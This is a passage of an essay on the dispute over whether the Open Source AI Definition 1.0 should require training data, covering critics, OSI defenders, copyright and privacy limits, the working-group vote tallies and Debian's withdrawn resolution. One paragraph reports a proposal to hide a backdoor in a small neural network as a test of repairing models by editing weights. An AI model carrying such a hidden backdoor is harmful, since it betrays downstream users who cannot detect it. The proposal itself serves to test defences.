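2. The source is the preferred form for modification.
3. For a trained model, that form includes the training data.
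4. So a model released without its training data is not open source.

### Four critics

Barker, in *The Open Source AI Definition is not fit for purpose*, takes the strictest position. To learn how a model would differ if it had never seen part of its data, someone has to retrain it on exactly the rest. With only a similar dataset, they can't separate the effect of removing that part from the effect of the substituted data. Barker would therefore require the complete data under an open licence, and he accepts that no large language model could then qualify.

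Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US nonprofit, is less sure. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) calls openly licensed training sets the ideal, and the preferred form for modification. But he does not know whether a system with anything less necessarily fails its users, and he expects the best minds to need at least a decade to find out. He wanted the OSI to publish "recommendations" in the meantime, and planned to run for its board on that single issue. Much of his argument is about timing and would hold even if the third premise were false.

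Sam Johnston, who was developing an open source personal AI system, was the most persistent critic in the OSI's forum. He compared a model without its data to a recipe that calls for mermaid tears. But in *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, he proposed a weaker requirement than Barker's. Developers would have to supply their datasets but could use material that anyone can download, even without an open licence. His example was Common Crawl, a free copy of a large part of the web. Another participant replied that Common Crawl itself relies on fair use, a US copyright doctrine, so Debian could not rely on having the right to redistribute the data.

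Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, took part in the drafting and thought people needed the data to study and modify a model. His main objection was to the name. In *Open Source AI is open-washing by any way of looking at it*, posted as zack (2024), he recalls asking for either two terms, such as "open weight" and "open source", or levels 1 to 4 according to whether the data was open, public, obtainable or private. Neither was adopted, but he still considered the definition better than nothing, and the Open Source Initiative lists him among the first endorsers. His levels would have helped users, because under version 1.0 a model with fully open data and one trained on secret patient records can carry the same label.

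### Whether a model has a source

Phipps had rejected the third premise before any of these critics wrote, saying in his 2023 keynote that data is not the preferred form for modifying a model. He returned to the subject after the release. Hackaday lists him in *FLOSS Weekly* episode 813, a December 2024 conversation about open source AI, retrocomputing and politics. He also appeared with Maffulli in episode 816 the next month, and gave the Paris talk.

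Carlo Piana, the OSI's chair, disputed the second premise in *The Open Source AI Definition* (Piana, 2024), telling a legal conference that AI models have no "source" and that people need open models. The OSI had argued similarly in the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, where it advised people to stop looking for the source of AI and to ask which components they need in order to change the output for a given input.

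That question about modification is sensible, but like Phipps's claim about the preferred form, it does not address studying a model. Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of Lightning AI, told BigDATAwire (2024) that he wished the OSI had required open training data, and he treated the data as at least a significant part of a model's source.

At a discussion Barker led at OggCamp, a UK open source event, one person also replied to the first premise, comparing training data to a programmer's private working notes, which open source has never required. Others disagreed. The comparison is weak because training produces the model from the data, whereas a compiler doesn't use the programmer's notes.

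The Open Source Initiative's *How we passed the AI conundrums* offers a better comparison, with the text editor Emacs. People call Emacs open source even on a Mac, where it depends on Apple's proprietary compiler and libraries, so they can study Emacs but not everything underneath it. A critic answered in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* that training data is tied to a model's output in a way that libraries are not. Emacs should still edit text in the same way if someone replaces a system library with an equivalent one, but a model trained on different data has learned different things.

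Brockmeier (2024) reported a more practical defence from the OSI's board in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, written for the Linux news site LWN. Thierry Carrez, the vice chair, said that rebuilding models is not a practical goal if only a handful of companies and governments can afford it, and pointed to cheaper ways of fine-tuning and patching them. Readers replied that people can already rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that few people had computers or compilers in the early days of open source either. The definition covers small models as well as large ones, so the cost of training a huge model is a poor reason to exempt all developers from releasing their training data.

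Still, having the data does not guarantee that anyone can use it. Zhou told the Open Source Initiative in 2022 that training a network in reasonable time takes graphics processors, which need non-free drivers. Debian therefore could not reproduce such models on its own infrastructure.

### Copyright, privacy and the size of the niche

Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who became director of developer policy at GitHub, made the fullest legal case for data information in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*. Reda writes that open source software combines access to the source code with a licence to reuse it. This works because the developer owns the code or has permission to pass it on, but AI developers often train on works they have no right to republish.

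The EU, Japan and Singapore have copyright exceptions that allow people to copy works for text and data mining, including AI training. The EU's exceptions do not allow them to put the copies online, which was the problem with the medical lab's web crawl. But a developer can publish a list of the exact versions of the pages used and explain how to collect and process them. As long as the owners have not opted out of mining, someone else can then build the same dataset without either of them breaking the law.

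Reda also doubts that developers can solve the problem by using only public domain works. Reports by US government employees are free of copyright in the United States but not elsewhere. The first version of Mickey Mouse is out of copyright in the US, but Germany still protects it because of an 1892 treaty. Someone who copies a work only has to follow the law of the country where they copy it, but if they publish it online, they have to follow the law wherever people can open the page. Reda concludes that under an open-data rule, the mining exceptions would help only proprietary AI.

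A forum participant replying to the Interconnects article objected to this kind of argument, saying that no definition forces anyone to publish data illegally, because developers can call their model freeware instead. This seems right. A programmer who can't publish source code because of a contract has a good excuse, but the program is still not open source. Reda shows that a strict label would be hard to earn, and that even Johnston's compromise could require illegal publication in Europe. But a developer's legal reason for withholding something doesn't give users any more freedom.

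Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold data, because publishing patient records could harm the patients. The OSI gives the example of a model that recognises bone cancer from images nobody can share. It argues that another team could train a similar model on its own X-rays, given the code, a full account of the training and an anonymised sample, though version 1.0 doesn't require the sample. If the definition required the data itself, open source AI would be shut out of medicine and any other field that needs personal data.

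The OSI adds that freely shareable data is a tiny fraction of what powerful systems need, so an open-data rule would confine open source AI to a niche. A participant in the forum thread *Training data access* expected few models to qualify besides toy examples and research models. Barker agrees about the facts, at least for large language models, but doesn't think a definition has to include such models.

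The niche would be larger under Johnston's rule than under Barker's. In the forum thread *Report on working group recommendations*, one participant observed that even Pythia would fail a strict test, because its published dataset, the Pile, contained works without open licences. Johnston would accept such a dataset if people could get it. Olmo could pass his test, and so could Pythia until the Pile went offline. The OSI's warning is therefore a better argument against Barker's rule than against Johnston's.

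### Adapting a model and removing a dataset

Suppose the clinic wants the lab's diagnosis model to write discharge letters instead, and fine-tunes it on a few thousand of its own letters. The original training data might help the staff check what the model has already been trained on, but they can fine-tune it without that data. Phipps's claim about the preferred form fits this case well.

Suppose the clinic finds that one of the textbooks in the training data gives dangerous drug doses. Fine-tuning might correct the answers the staff think to test, but they have to retrain the model without the book to be sure it has no influence. A good description of the data is enough if they can download or buy everything else. But if the rest includes patient records that only the developer holds, they have to substitute their own. The new model will then also have learned from different patients, so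 if it misses a disease that the old model caught, the clinic can't tell which change was responsible. Barker raises this objection, which version 1.0 does not answer.

If the patient records themselves are the problem, however, the clinic can leave them all out and train on the rest, which doesn't require a copy of the records. Their secrecy is an obstacle only if the clinic wants to keep some or all of them in the training data.

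In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), Zhou proposed a sharper test of the claim that weights are the preferred form. He would use a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, to hide a backdoor in a small neural network, then ask people to repair the network by editing its weights. He worried that if Debian distributed a model and someone later found a backdoor, everyone downstream would be affected.

### How the working groups ranked training data

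Critics also complained that the drafting process had settled the question in advance. The four working groups had voted on which components people need for each freedom, and Joyce compared each component's total with the average. Components with at least twice the average were ranked "required", while those between the average and one and a half times the average, including training datasets, were ranked "maybe required". Draft 0.0.6 required only components ranked "likely required" or higher, so it did not require training datasets.

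That September, Johnston counted the votes again in a thread that began as the Open Source Initiative's *We heard you*, a request for less repetitive discussion. The two counts of votes for training datasets were:

| Freedom | OSI's count | Johnston's count |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 1 | 6 |
| Study | 13 | 15 |
| Modify | 6 | 6 |
| Share | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 28 |

The counts differed because members of the Llama 2 group could cast negative votes, which the OSI had subtracted from the other groups' totals. Two of that group's members worked for Meta. The OSI first defended the figures, but in *We heard you* it apologised and conceded that Johnston was right. Joyce explained that she had dropped the negative option after the first group because it made voting too complicated. The OSI later reported that it had removed the negative votes and got the same results.

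Johnston's own figures mostly support this. The 27 components in his tally average just under 20 votes, so 28 votes is still only "maybe required". But he suggested counting training and testing data together, which would raise the total to 32, above the cutoff. The vote doesn't give either side much of a mandate, because the outcome depends on whether the two are combined.

Adding up votes across the four freedoms was a mistake in any case. Nobody needs training data to share a model, so training data was bound to get few votes for that freedom. But the definition requires all four freedoms, so a component needed only for study is still necessary. On either count, more than half of the votes for training data were for study.

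The OSI gave two explanations for where it drew the line. Joyce said at the time that votes dropped sharply at that point. In a later report, the OSI said the line was arbitrary and was meant to test the hypothesis that a definition without a data requirement would still exclude models like Llama. It described the vote as a signal for public comment and said that some people mistook it for democratic representation.

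Kühn charges that the OSI refused to require data because it wanted existing systems to qualify, and that this gave companies with such systems too much influence. The first claim is partly true, since the board did demand real examples and the reviewers asked whether they could keep Pythia in while leaving out Llama, Grok and Phi. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Olmo's dataset was already public and Olmo could have served as an example under a rule like Johnston's. And Llama doesn't meet the definition, even if Meta hoped it would.

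Carrez said the board had no strong position on the definition at first, and that he was "very sympathetic" to the dissenters. He came to think that the goal was to repeat in AI the success of open source, and that this took more than translating the old definition. Zacchiroli, who had been outvoted, wrote in *We heard you* that the votes showed an even split on data, not a consensus. He called the OSI's choice a political one that it was entitled to make, which is probably the fairest description of what happened.

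### Debian's cancelled vote

Debian's view matters because the OSI based the original Open Source Definition on Debian's free software guidelines. In January 2025 a contributor to the Debian mailing list warned that many people mistook the project's AI policy for an official position. Zhou tried to get Debian to adopt an official position.

The proposal in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) opened for discussion on 21 April with eight seconders. Under it, a model released under a free licence but without its original training data or program would not meet Debian's free software guidelines. Debian could not include such a model in "main", the section of its archive reserved for free software. The proposal left open whether Debian could include it in the "non-free" section.

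Thorsten Glaser's *Counter-Proposal* (2025) went further and required developers to train only on works they had obtained and used legally, and to honour every licence. The LWN reader geofft (2025) pointed out in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* that the proposal also treated anything a generative model produces as a derivative of its training data. Debian would then have had to reject much software written with AI assistance. geofft also found Zhou's proposal unclear about whether Debian itself had to host the training data, which could be enormous.

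Developers disagreed about the third premise. Aigars Mahinovs wrote that training data is not source code, and wouter (2025), in *Proposal*, replied that this was an opinion, not a fact.

Zhou withdrew the proposal in May. He thought the community was "underprepared" to vote, partly because nobody knew how many existing packages the rule would affect, and he wanted to scan the archive first. Debian therefore neither accepted nor rejected the OSI's approach to data. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) describes a vote held that August on a separate question, whether contributors may use AI tools in their work for Debian.

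### Proposals to revise the definition

Some of the work on data has moved away from the definition. In *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, a white paper that grew out of the OSI's Paris workshop, Tarkowski (2025) recommends publishing more open data and creating trusts or cooperatives to manage data that people can't share openly. A data trust could, for example, let outside researchers study a hospital's records without putting the records online. This would help researchers study AI models, and perhaps retrain them, but they would need the trust's permission.

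Two of the definition's early critics had not changed their minds when FOSS Force (2025) interviewed them in September 2025. Bruce Perens, a co-founder of the OSI who wrote the original definition, thinks that definition already works for AI. He said companies were still misusing the term "open source" a year later and most AI vendors did not accept the OSI's authority. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK and is a former OSI board member, would keep the existing definitions for software and data and add one for models only where they leave a gap. Her proposal would avoid the argument over what a whole system must include, but users would have to check each part separately.

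The OSI had meanwhile begun its own review. It was due to report in October 2025 on recommendations to its board for an updated version, according to All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025). The meetings and the research post it announced in 2026 continue that work, but version 1.0 remained in force that November. Kühn had predicted that the text would be hard to tighten once developers relied on it, because the OSI would have to tell some of them that their systems were no longer open source.
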